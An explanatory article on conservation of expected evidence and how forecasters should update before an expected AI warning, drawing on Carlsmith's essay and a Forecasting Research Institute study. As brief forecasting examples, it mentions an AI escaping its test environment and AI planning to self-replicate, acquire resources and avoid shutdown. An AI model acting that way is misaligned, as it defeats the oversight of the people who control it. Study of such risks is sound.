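# Conservation of expected evidence and updating before a predictable AI warning

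## The theorem and what it says about warnings

In probability theory, conservation of expected evidence is the theorem that a person's belief before a piece of evidence arrives must equal the average of the beliefs they could hold afterward, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The mathematics is much older than the name, which comes from *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and the dangers of AI.

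The theorem bears on a common attitude to those dangers. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) observes that many people find the existing arguments for alarm too thin and are waiting for more evidence. Some of them expect that an alarming incident will come before any catastrophe and that they will take the danger more seriously after it. In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked why people who can already see that coming don't take the danger more seriously today.

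### Credence and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Most philosophers who work with credences accept two rules for them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out. The first is that credences must behave like probabilities, so none is negative and the credences in a full set of rival possibilities add up to 1. The second is that when you learn that something is true, and nothing else, you should reduce your credence in every possibility it rules out to zero and scale up your other credences by a common factor until they add up to 1 again.

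Suppose you walk past a neighbour's house in the evening and wonder whether she is home. Let H be the claim that she is home, and E the event that her kitchen light is on. You have passed the house on 100 evenings like this one. She was home on 50 of them, and the light was on for 45 of those. She was out on the other 50, and on 15 of those she had forgotten to switch the light off. Before you look, your credence in H is 50%.

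Your conditional credence in H given E, written P(H|E), is your credence in H supposing that E occurs. The light was on for 60 evenings, and she was in on 45 of them, so P(H|E) is 75%. If you see the light, you rule out the 40 dark evenings, and your credence becomes 75%. If the window is dark, you rule out the 60 bright evenings. She was in on 5 of the remaining 40, so your credence falls to 12.5%.

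Bayes' rule gives the same answer without a tally of evenings:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

Here that is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6, or 0.75. The term P(E|H) is the probability of the light given that she is in, and it measures how strongly the hypothesis predicts the evidence. Statisticians call it the "likelihood" of H, which is easy to mistake for the probability that H is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls this word choice unfortunate but now unavoidable.

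For working on paper there is a handier version, which the textbook *Think Bayes, Second Edition* gives in terms of odds. The odds on H are P(H) divided by P(not-H), so a credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. To update, multiply the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false:

likelihood ratio = P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)

The light is on 90% of the time when she is in and 30% of the time when she is out, a ratio of 3 to 1. If the light is on, odds of 1 to 1 that she is in become 3 to 1, which is 75% again. If it is off, the ratio is 10% to 70%, or 1 to 7, so the odds become 1 to 7, which is 12.5%.

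The ratio matters because a high P(E|H) doesn't support H by itself. If the neighbour left her light on every night, whether or not she was in, you could be certain that the light would be on if she was in. But seeing it would tell you nothing about whether she was in, because the ratio would be 1.

### The theorem and its proof

Conservation of expected evidence, for a hypothesis H and an event E that may or may not occur, is the equation

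P(H) = P(E)P(H|E) + P(not-E)P(H|not-E)

The right-hand side is your expected future credence, which is the sum of each credence you might come to hold times the probability that you will hold it. The proof takes two lines.

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(E)P(H|E) + P(not-E)P(H|not-E)

The first line holds because if H is true, either E is true too or it isn't. The second uses the definition of conditional credence, by which P(H and E) equals P(E) times P(H|E), and likewise for not-E. In the neighbour example, a 60% chance of ending at 75% contributes 45 percentage points and a 40% chance of ending at 12.5% contributes 5, which add up to your starting credence of 50%.

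The theorem holds for any number of outcomes; with ten, the sum has ten terms. Mathematicians call the general result the law of total expectation. For any uncertain quantity, the average of the estimates you would make after learning something equals the estimate you make before. The version for beliefs uses the quantity that is 1 if H is true and 0 if H is false, because your estimate of that quantity is your credence in H.

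One assumption hides in the word "future". The proof concerns only the credences you have now, including your conditional ones. It becomes a claim about what you will believe tomorrow if you are going to find out whether E occurred and will then update by Bayes' rule. (Van Fraassen's principle of Reflection deals with the wider matter of when to defer to a credence you foresee holding.)

Moving the terms around brings out a balance:

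P(E) × [P(H|E) − P(H)] = P(not-E) × [P(H) − P(H|not-E)]

The left side is the rise in credence that E would bring, times the probability of E. The right side is the fall that the absence of E would bring, times the probability of that absence. Because the two sides are equal, if E would raise your credence, its absence must lower it. When E is very probable, the rise must be small compared with the fall, because the fall is multiplied by a much smaller probability. Yudkowsky applies this to a scientist who is confident in a theory and expects an experiment to support it. Success can raise the scientist's confidence only a little, while failure must lower it a lot.

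### Spee's witch trials

Yudkowsky opened his essay with a case in which people broke the rule, with terrible results. Friedrich Spee, a German Jesuit who heard the confessions of condemned witches, published an anonymous attack on the trials, the *Cautio Criminalis*, in 1631. The chapters translated as *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting* follow an accused woman whom Spee calls Gaia. If she has led a bad life, the judges take that as strong evidence, since one evil makes another easy to believe, but they find a good life equally strong evidence, because witches hide behind a show of virtue. Once she is in prison, they treat fear as proof of a bad conscience and calm as typical of witches. If she answers the charges well, her eloquence becomes a further charge. When people hear they have been denounced, the judges take running as a sign of guilt and staying as a sign that the devil is holding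 them in place.

In a numerical version of one of these dilemmas, a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that Gaia is a witch. He would raise his estimate to 40% if she showed fear and to 35% if she did not. The average of those two estimates, weighted by the probability of each reaction, must lie between 35% and 40%, so it cannot equal 30%. The judge has made a mistake, though the arithmetic alone can't identify it. Perhaps one of the two reactions should count in her favour. Or perhaps he already had grounds for an estimate between 35% and 40% before he looked at her face.

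A bystander at a single trial would not notice anything wrong, because he would see only that this woman was afraid and hear the judge explain why fear points to guilt. Spee had heard enough confessions to know how judges reasoned in every case. For Yudkowsky, this is why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment. He applies the same test to the claim that the absence of sabotage was evidence of a secret Japanese-American fifth column. Anyone who believes that claim must also accept that sabotage would have been evidence against a fifth column.

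### A warning as evidence

From here on, an "AI warning" means an AI incident or finding, short of catastrophe, that people take as a sign of greater danger to come. For example, an AI system might break out of the environment where its developers are testing it. Terminology in this area varies. The research group AI Impacts records a definition of "warning shot" that requires a global catastrophe that lowers later risk by making people more concerned. It also records a term closer to "warning" as used here, "warning sign", which means any event that increases concern about an existential risk, with or without large-scale harm.

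Much of the writing on the subject, such as *Warning shots* (2026), is about whether an event of this kind would prompt governments and the public to act. The theorem bears only on the separate question of whether the event is good evidence of danger.

Let H be the hypothesis that AI will cause a catastrophe, and let E be the event that a particular warning, described in advance, occurs within a stated period. Suppose someone has a credence of 10% in H. She gives E a 98% chance if H is true. She also gives it an 89% chance if H is false, because she expects powerful new systems to misbehave in alarming ways even if people learn to control them in time. These figures are illustrative, but the view behind them is an ordinary one.

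Suppose there are 1,000 equally probable ways the future could go. In 100 of them AI causes a catastrophe, and the warning occurs in 98 of those. In the other 900 there is no catastrophe, and the warning occurs in 801. So the warning occurs in 899 cases, and catastrophe follows in 98 of them, or about 10.9%. In the remaining 101 cases the period passes without the warning, and 2 of those end in catastrophe, or about 2%.

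| Outcome | Probability | Later credence in H | Change (points) | Probability × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warning occurs | 89.9% | 10.9% | +0.9 | +0.81 |
| The warning does not occur | 10.1% | 2.0% | −8.0 | −0.81 |

The last column adds up to zero, as the theorem requires. A vivid and frightening event that would precede nearly every catastrophe raises her credence by less than one percentage point, because its likelihood ratio is only about 1.1 (98% divided by 89%). She would learn much more from the quiet outcome, which she does not expect, because its ratio of 2% to 11% cuts the odds of catastrophe to less than a fifth of what they were.

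Surprising evidence can change a credence far more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the 1919 solar eclipse, when Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the bending of starlight that Einstein had predicted. Physicists had not taken the result for granted, and it greatly strengthened their belief in general relativity. When a hypothesis H guarantees the evidence E, Bayes' rule simplifies to P(H|E) = P(H) / P(E), so observing evidence that had a probability of 20% raises the credence in H from 10% to 50%. However, a surprising event leaves the credence in H unchanged if it is equally improbable whether or not H is true.

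*Warning shots for AI existential risk* makes the same point about warnings, which is that an event an observer had completely predicted does not change that observer's beliefs. It therefore lists being unexpected among the conditions for a warning to succeed. Its example is an AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Such attacks have precedents and are familiar from films, and experts have warned of them for years, so another would surprise few people. To change minds, the attack would have to do unusually severe or widespread damage, or the AI would have to be more useful to the attackers than anyone had thought. In the terms used here, the severe attack is a different E from the ordinary one, with its own probabilities under H and not-H, so a person can be nearly certain of the ordinary attack and still learn a great deal from the severe one.

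Some people in the AI debate reason like Spee's judges. Someone who would count the warning as a sign of danger cannot also count its absence as one, on the ground that the systems must be hiding what they can do. Likewise, an optimist who would take a quiet period as a sign that AI is safe cannot also take an incident as a sign of safety, on the ground that the safeguards caught the problem. Either reading may be right, but no one can consistently hold both.

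### The argument

Someone who expects a warning can apply the theorem to her own beliefs. "More worried" here means having a higher credence in H, however she feels.

1. A warning is likely.
2. After the warning, I would be more worried than I am now.
3. My present credence does not reflect this.
4. So my present credence is wrong.

The first two premises do not imply the conclusion. Both are true of the person in the example, since the warning has a probability of about 90% and would raise her credence. Yet 10% is the right credence for her to hold now, because a less likely but much larger fall offsets the likely rise. The argument therefore depends on premise 3. A present credence reflects an expected warning only if it equals the expected future credence, which depends as much on what she would believe without the warning as on what she would believe after it. People who say they would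 be more worried after an incident have often not considered how much less worried they would be if it did not happen.

Even when premise 3 is true, the theorem shows only that her numbers are inconsistent, which puts her in the same position as the judge with his 30%. Her present credence may be too low, which is the argument's conclusion. But she may instead have overestimated the chance of the warning, or she may expect to react more strongly than the warning would justify. To reach 4, she needs a reason to trust those other numbers more than her present credence.

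## Working out today's credence from a warning you expect

You account for a possible warning in advance by setting today's credence equal to your expected future credence, so that it already reflects the warning in proportion to its probability. You can calculate this credence once you have estimated how likely the warning is and what your credence would be with and without it.

### The procedure

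1. State H, with a date, and note the credence you would give it offhand.
2. State the warning E, also with a date, so precisely that anyone could tell afterward whether it had happened.
3. Estimate the probability of E.
4. Estimate your credence in H if E happens, and again if it doesn't.
5. Multiply each of those two credences by the probability of its outcome, and add the results.
6. Compare the total with your offhand credence.
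7. If they differ, decide which number to change.

Defining H and the warning takes more work than the arithmetic. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute in which H was that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below 1 million for a million years. AI would count as the cause only if more than 80% of a chosen panel believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developed after 2022. One of the study's warnings was that by 2030 an AI system would cause more than 10,000 deaths, or more than $10 billion of damage, within three days.

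Suppose someone's offhand credence in that H is 5%. She gives the warning a 30% chance. If it happened she would put H at 20%, and if 2030 passed without it she would put H at 4%. Her total is

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 4% = 6% + 2.8% = 8.8%

Her numbers are inconsistent, so at least one has to change. The table shows the value each would need if she kept the others.

| Number she changes | Old value | New value |
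|---|---|---|
| Credence in H today | 5% | 8.8% |
| Probability of the warning | 30% | 6.25% |
| Credence in H if the warning happens | 20% | 7.3% |
| Credence in H if it does not | 4% | none will do |

No value works in the last row because the futures with the warning already contribute 6%, more than her offhand 5%. P(E) times P(H|E) can never exceed P(H), which gives a quick check before doing the full sum. Carlsmith applies this check to a sceptic who keeps her credence below 0.1% because no leading journal has published the case for alarm. If she thinks such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing in the next few years and would raise her credence above 1%, her credence today should already be above 0.1%.

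The choice in the seventh step depends on which number she has the best grounds for. Her offhand credence is often the least well supported, because she produced it before thinking about any particular future. But someone who has spent years on the overall estimate and two minutes on her predicted reaction to a disaster should probably distrust the prediction.

The fourth step also needs care, because a conditional credence reflects everything you would learn from the warning, not only what the warning would cause. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of new AI regulations in the United States. The rules might make a catastrophe less likely, but news that Congress had passed them might also mean that AI had developed in a way alarming enough to make Congress act. A person could sensibly favour the rules and still be more worried on hearing that they had passed. To account for an expected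 warning in today's credence, you need the credence you would hold after hearing the news.

### Carlsmith's example

Carlsmith works through a case of this kind in his essay. He was writing soon after the release of GPT-4, and the event he considers is that GPT-6, then two generations away, turns out to be "scary smart". Suppose you give that an 80% chance. You would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it happened and at 10% if it didn't. Then your credence today should be

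0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 40% + 2% = 42%

Someone who imagines GPT-6 only as an abstract possibility might put her credence in catastrophe at 10%, without dividing the future into cases. If a friend presses her to divide it, she agrees that a scary smart GPT-6 would be bad news and says 20% if it arrives and 10% if it doesn't. With the same 80% chance that it arrives, her total is 18%. Then GPT-6 comes out, as smart as she expected, and she finds that her credence is 50%.

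Some of that jump is legitimate, because she was only 80% sure the model would come out and now she is certain. By her own figures, that should take her from 18% to 20%. The other 30 points come from her reacting more strongly than she said she would. If she had known her real reaction in advance, she would have started at 42% and risen by 8 points when the model came out.

Carlsmith uses a bet to show how the mismatch would lose her money. Before GPT-6 appears, someone offers to buy a ticket from her for $30 if the model turns out to be scary smart. The ticket pays $100 if AI causes a catastrophe (Carlsmith sets aside the problem of collecting). She expects her credence to be 20% if the model is scary smart, which would make the ticket worth $20 to her, so she agrees to sell. The model is scary smart, her credence goes to 50%, and she has to sell for $30 a ticket that she now values at $50.

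So far she has only made a bet she regrets, and she will keep the $30 if no catastrophe comes. But a buyer who foresaw her change of mind could guarantee that she loses money. Once she is at 50%, he offers to sell the ticket back to her for $45, which looks cheap. She accepts, and is now down $15 whether or not a catastrophe comes. To profit even if GPT-6 disappoints, he adds a side bet at her own odds, in which she wins $1 if the model is scary smart and loses $4 if it isn't. She ends up $14 poorer if it is scary smart and $4 poorer if it isn't, although every bet looked fair or better to her when she took it. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

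The bets show only that her 20% and her 50% are inconsistent. She could also avoid the loss by staying at 20% when the model arrives, if she thought her calmer judgment was better.

### Carlsmith's correction of his own estimate

Carlsmith had made a mistake of this kind himself. In a 2021 report, he estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build the relevant systems, meaning advanced AI that can plan and act for itself, by then. The catastrophe can't happen unless those systems are built, so the chance of catastrophe if they are built is 5% divided by 65%, or 7.7%. His estimates therefore committed him to being about 92% confident, once such systems existed, that humanity would avoid catastrophe.

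When he pictured that moment, he expected to be much more than 8% worried, because he would be looking at machines, perhaps billions of them, that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion. He soon decided that his overall credence of 5% was too low and more than doubled it. An overall credence of 10% would have implied about 15% once the systems existed.

The building of the systems is a precondition of the catastrophe rather than a warning of it, but the arithmetic is the same. What Carlsmith did was run the procedure backward. He started from the overall credence and worked out what he was committed to believing later:

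P(H|E) = [P(H) − P(not-E)P(H|not-E)] / P(E)

A single division was enough in his case because the term for not-E was roughly zero. Working backward is often easier than working forward because you only have to check whether you can believe the conditional credence you are already committed to, rather than produce one from nothing.

He isn't worried about how the change looks. He writes that new evidence between the two estimates may have justified some of it, or he may just have been wrong, in which case it's best to say so. Someone who finds that her old estimate was badly off shouldn't understate the new one to make the old one look better.

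### Why people react to what they already knew

It is odd for someone to say 20% in advance and 50% on the day when the event is exactly the one she described. Carlsmith's explanation is that a person can accept something "with the head" while "the gut" still expects ordinary life. When she states a probability for a distant, abstract event, nothing in front of her is frightening, so her gut doesn't affect her estimate. When the event happens, she feels it in her gut and raises her estimate as though she had learned something new.

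Carlsmith compares this to young men who go off to war. Some start with a false picture. Others would have said, if asked, that the trenches would be horrible and that they would probably see friends die, and they still come home changed. Similarly, a patient whose doctor tells her she has months to live has always known that she would die. Carlsmith thinks that she and the second group of soldiers "realize" something they already believed. He also quotes a remark, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935. The risk is abstract only in the mind of the person thinking about it, and the event, if it comes, will be as concrete as any other.

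Carlsmith's best evidence is a case where he could check his own prediction. He had been wondering whether we live in a computer simulation, and a friend remarked that intelligent agents on Earth would soon be living in simulations of their own. Carlsmith agreed. Some months later, in April 2023, researchers published a paper in which 25 AI agents lived in a small simulated town and organized a Valentine's Day party. When he looked at the picture of the town, he felt more inclined to think that he was in a simulation. But a year earlier he would have given a very high probability to seeing something like it, so by the rule, the paper should hardly have changed his credence.

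Carlsmith is reporting on his own mind, and his report doesn't rule out a more ordinary explanation. He grants that people who meet a new AI system learn details they hadn't predicted, and that some of those details may be good evidence. But he looks for the feeling of having already had all the pieces. His friend Trevor Levin suggested calling this skill "noticing your non-confusion".

Gut reactions can also be too weak. Carlsmith points out that people who expected to be frightened by a machine that could plan or use language have sometimes felt little when they met one. They had imagined it arriving in a strange future, but their surroundings were still ordinary when it came. So there is no standard correction, such as adding 20 points to every abstract estimate. For the fourth step, you can imagine where you would be when you heard the news, what the system had done, and what you would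 say to a friend that evening, before giving the number. Carlsmith generally trusts the number he would give up close, though he wouldn't trust a nervous flyer's estimate, made on board, of the chance of a crash.

He suggests applying this to the question of whether AI systems are sentient. He expects that some will soon argue for their own sentience as well as a person could, through a lifelike and likeable human face. People who can foresee being moved by that should decide now how much it ought to count. If such charming systems would appear whether or not any of them could feel, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and people should resolve in advance not to be moved.

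### A study of people doing the exercise

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, people who disagreed about AI wrote these numbers down. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds, and it ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The eleven sceptics were nine "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) and two experts. The eleven people in the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, recruited largely through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, arguing online and joining video calls in pairs, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

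Over the course of the project, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take the danger more seriously that spring. Members of each group could summarize the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they kept disagreeing. Scholars in other fields also report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of participants in such projects, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify either way.

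The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", which are questions whose answers would change their credence in catastrophe. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions that participants spent about ten minutes on, and participants gave four questions an hour each. All but one would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants stated the probability of a "yes" and their credence in catastrophe given a "yes". The researchers used these and the participant's overall credence to calculate the credence given a "no". For example, if someone has an overall credence of 20%, gives a "yes" a 35% chance, and would move to 28% on a "yes", they must move to 15.7% on a "no".

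The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI could make workable plans to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the crux's effect with the pair of opponents in the middle of the range on this question, who are given the aliases Blake and Yael.

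| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in H now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Probability of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Credence in H with the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Credence in H without it | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Each column passes the test. Yael's 31.5% chance of 30.5% and 68.5% chance of 19.4% average out at 22.9%, where she started. But the finding would not bring the two of them together. Yael would become much more worried and Blake barely at all, so the gap would grow to 30 points. They would come closer only if 2030 arrived without the finding, because then Yael would relax. Since both think that the likelier outcome, they should expect to disagree slightly less. The study puts the expected reduction at about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points. (The precise figure, 5.35%, is the crux's score on a logarithmic measure of disagreement.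 Plain subtraction, with the study's compromise probability of 22% for the finding, gives about 1 point.)

A crux can matter more to one person than to a pair. By their own numbers, at least half of the people in each group had a question that was 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. In one example from the researchers' notes, a concerned person at 25% sees a 20% chance of good news that would take her down to 6.2%, and she would go up to 29.7% if it never came. In another, a sceptic at 1% sees a 20% chance of bad news that would take him up to 3.37%, and he would go down to 0.41% without it. These are the best questions that a group of well-informed people found in two months, yet the more likely answer moves the concerned person by less than 5 points and the sceptic by about half a point.

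### What the sceptics' numbers allow

Two of the study's questions were about the kind of disaster people usually have in mind when they say a warning would change their view. The first was about the single large disaster already described, with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The second was about a disaster with at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage, followed within three years by another with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage. Participants answered the second question twice, first in about ten minutes and later in about an hour. The table gives the median answers.

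| Warning by 2030 | Sceptics: probability | Sceptics: credence in H if it happens | Concerned: probability | Concerned: credence in H if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single disaster | 3% | 0.25% | 17% | 32% |
| Escalating, ten minutes | 0.2% | 0.32% | 9% | 37% |
| Escalating, one hour | 0.25% | 1.30% | 5% | 17% |

The median sceptic would go from 0.10% to 0.25% after the single disaster. The quick check sets a ceiling on how probable she can think that disaster is. At 40%, the futures with the disaster would contribute 40% of 0.25%, which is her entire 0.10%, and nothing would be left for the futures without it. So 40% is the most she can say. The sceptics said 3%, far below the ceiling. (Since each figure is a median, the four in a row may belong to four different people, and the sum is only a rough guide to what any one of them thought.)

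The sceptics' numbers are therefore consistent, and their current credence in catastrophe already takes the warning into account. The possibility of a warning accounts for less than a tenth of that credence, because they think a warning so unlikely. An opponent who wants them to be more worried today would do better to dispute the 3% chance they give the warning than to ask how they would feel after it. If the median sceptic came to think the warning 50% likely and kept her other views, she would have to raise her credence in catastrophe to about 0.17% before anything had happened.

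For escalating disasters the ceiling is lower, at about 31% using the ten-minute answers and 8% using the one-hour answers, and the sceptics are again far below it. The concerned group's answers are more troubling. After ten minutes' thought, the median participant said that such disasters would raise their credence to 37%. After an hour the median was 17%, below where the group had started. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Perhaps some had come to think a disaster in the 2020s would frighten governments into acting in time. Whatever the reason, a conditional credence that can fall by half when people think for longer only weakly supports a conclusion about what to believe today.

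One sceptic, whose forecast began at 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million, applied the argument about expected warnings to it. On a call, they asked how likely events in the next seven years were to change their mind. They put the chance at about 50% and said the change would almost certainly be upward. They wrote that "the obvious" then occurred to them, which was that their forecast might be too low, and they raised it tenfold.

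This person should certainly have raised their credence somewhat, because a 50% chance of it going up has to be balanced by a chance of it going down, and they saw almost none. But the size of the increase depends on how far up it would go, which they didn't say. If their credence would stay at its original level in the half of futures without a warning, a tenfold rise now would be right only if it would reach 19 times that level in the other half.

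The study also gives some evidence that people may predict their own reactions poorly. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their estimates. But after officials began paying much more attention to AI risk in the spring of 2023, three of these participants cut their estimates because of it, one from 60% to 30%. This is an imperfect test because attention isn't a policy, but Rosenberg and colleagues still count it as an inconsistency. They also say that little evidence exists on whether anyone makes conditional forecasts of this kind well.

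In 2024 the institute was also working on a related project, AI Conditional Trees, which uses forecasts from AI experts to build a tree of conditional probabilities. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) followed the collaboration with a peer-reviewed article in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "the limits of adversarial collaboration". Most of the original questions will have answers in 2030, when researchers can compare participants' actual beliefs with the ones they predicted.

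### Common errors

A vaguely defined warning makes any credence worked out from it unreliable. Carlsmith says "scary smart" can mean whatever you like, which is fine for illustrating the calculation, but someone using it for a real forecast could decide afterward that almost any model had or hadn't qualified. Vagueness also creates apparent disagreements. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who already fears AI pictures a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic pictures a laboratory result that technically meets the wording. The two report very different conditional credences, though they might react the same way to any actual event.

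The remedy is to settle the borderline cases before giving any numbers. For the escalating disasters, the researchers decided that deaths from AI drones in Ukraine would not count, since similar violence could have happened without the AI. A terrorist's bioweapon would count if it would have been impossible without advanced AI. They also decided not to count falls in share prices as damage.

But if the precise version of your warning wouldn't change your credence, you have probably defined something other than what you were worried about. Both groups, for example, thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek resources and self-preservation whatever their goals. When the researchers turned this into a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations, however, the median member of each group said that a "yes" would not change their credence at all. One member thought it too easy to demonstrate.

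The second error is to forget that the warning might not come. The crudest version is to reason that because you will be at 50% after the warning, you should be at 50% now. Carlsmith describes a reader who is about 95% sure that a candidate will win an election, sees that she will probably become surer, and decides to save time by going to 100%. She is ignoring the 5% chance that the candidate loses, which is why she was at 95% rather than 100%.

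A less obvious form of this mistake is to assume that your credence would stay the same if no warning came. Suppose your credence is 10% and you think a warning has a 50% chance of happening. You would move to 20% if it happened and stay at 10% if it didn't. Your expected future credence is then 15%, which doesn't match your current 10%. Either your credence should be 15% today, or it should fall if no warning comes. If you keep today's 10% and the 20% after a warning, it would have to fall to zero. News reports are unlikely to mention that an incident you expected didn't happen, so it helps to put the date you expected it by in a calendar.

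The last error is choosing conditional credences to fit an overall credence you have already stated. It is the hardest to catch because the arithmetic still works. Someone who has said 10%, and who sees an 80% chance of the warning, can pick 11% if it comes and 6% if it doesn't. The comparison in the sixth step will then always match, so it doesn't test her original 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's method had a similar weakness, because the researchers calculated the "no" branch from the overall credence, which made the numbers agree. They could catch only gross mistakes, such as giving something a 1% chance overall but a 50% chance if another event happened, when that event had a 10% chance. Of 647 sets of forecasts, they dropped 13, six for that kind of contradiction and seven because the "no" branch came out at exactly 0% or 100%.

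One defence is to estimate the conditional credences on a different day, without looking at the offhand number. Another is to turn them into likelihoods. Her 11% and 6% imply an 88% chance of the warning if AI will cause a catastrophe and a 79% chance if it won't. Carlsmith's 50% and 10% imply chances of 95% and 69%. Likelihoods are claims about the world rather than about her own state of mind, and she can argue about them with other people. If she can explain why the warning would occur nearly as often in a safe future as in a catastrophic one, she can keep her numbers. If she can't, she probably chose 11% because it was close to 10%.

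## How far, and in which direction, a credence may be expected to move

The theorem says that the expected change in a rational person's credence is zero. People often take it to mean that she can never foresee which way her credence will move next, because if she could, she would have moved it already. Even specialists put it this way. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models, describes the rule as saying that nobody should be able to predict the direction of an update, though the equation it tests is the correct one.

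In Carlsmith's counterexample, you are 99% sure that Trump has won an election, and you are about to open a newspaper that will settle it. You are therefore also 99% sure that your credence will rise to 100%. The 1% chance that it falls by 99 points exactly offsets the 99% chance that it rises by 1 point.

You can therefore foresee the direction of an update, sometimes with near certainty. What the theorem restricts is the size.

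### Limits on a rise

The quick check used earlier, that P(E) times P(H|E) can't exceed P(H), gives the limit for a single warning. Divide both sides by P(E):

P(H|E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

If you give a warning a 90% chance, seeing it can multiply your credence in a catastrophe by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A credence of 10% can rise to 11.1%, but only if the warning would come before every catastrophe. A warning with a 50% chance can at most double your credence. If the warning doesn't come, your credence can fall all the way to zero.

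A second limit is that the chance of your credence ever reaching x times its present value is at most 1/x, whatever evidence might raise it, including evidence you haven't thought of. Suppose you are at 10% and want to know the chance, q, that you will someday be at 30% or more. Imagine writing down your credence on the first day it reaches 30% or more, or on your last day if it never does. The credence you write down must average 10% across your possible futures, because on any day your expected future credence equals your current one, so this way of choosing the day can't change the average. The futures in which you reach 30% contribute at least q × 30% to that average, and the others can't contribute less than zero, so q is at most one third.

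Falls have a different limit from rises. A credence of 10% in H can have a 60% chance of halving to 5%, as long as it has a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%. The limit on a fall comes from applying the rule for rises, that a credence has at most a 1/k chance of rising k-fold, to not-H. When H falls from 10% to 5%, not-H rises from 90% to 95%. This is only a 1.06-fold rise, so the fall can have a probability of up to about 95%.

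The 1/x limit most constrains people with very low estimates. Carlsmith uses the example of the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that credence can give at most a 0.01% chance to ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%. If seeing GPT-6 raised her credence to 1%, she should have given that change no more than a one in 50,000 chance beforehand. And if she had thought it more likely than not that GPT-6 would be as impressive as it was, its impressiveness alone could raise her credence to no more than 0.00004%.

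Thorstad has since called his figure too generous. He also doubts that anyone can yet estimate AI risk in a methodologically sound way, and Carlsmith suspects that this is their larger disagreement. Thorstad's doubt weakens the argument against him, because someone who gives a number reluctantly, without thinking that such numbers mean much, hasn't committed himself to any view about his later numbers. The limit on expected movement counts against people who rely on a tiny number to dismiss the subject while expecting that a good demonstration would get their attention.

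To caution about extreme numbers, Carlsmith imagines someone pestered into giving a probability that the next American president will be a potato. She says one in 10^50 and then, a moment later, one in 10^40. Under the rule, she should have given such a change less than one chance in a billion, but it would be silly to conclude anything about her reasoning from this, since she never had a worked-out credence.

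The same arithmetic applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Someone 99.99% confident of catastrophe has a 0.01% credence in survival. If her confidence in catastrophe fell to 99%, her credence in survival would rise a hundredfold, to 1%, so she must be at least 99% sure that her confidence will never fall that far.

### How a small change can hide strong evidence

The newspaper raised your credence by only 1 point, even though a report of the result is very strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio that may be in the thousands. The change was small because your credence was already near 100%, where no evidence for H can raise it much.

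A warning that someone strongly expects may still be powerful evidence, depending on the prior probability of H. Suppose again that the warning has a 90% chance. If H has a 10% prior, catastrophes can account for at most 10 of those 90 percentage points, even if the warning comes before every one. At least 80 points must then come from safe futures, which make up only 90 points in all. The warning therefore has a probability of at least 80/90 in a safe future, and its likelihood ratio can't exceed 90/80. If H has a 90% prior, all 90 points can come from futures that end in catastrophe, and the likelihood ratio has no upper limit.

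| Credence in H before a 90%-likely warning | Highest possible credence after it | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.11 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 1.13 |
| 50% | 55.6% | 1.25 |
| 80% | 88.9% | 2 |
| 90% | 100% | no limit |

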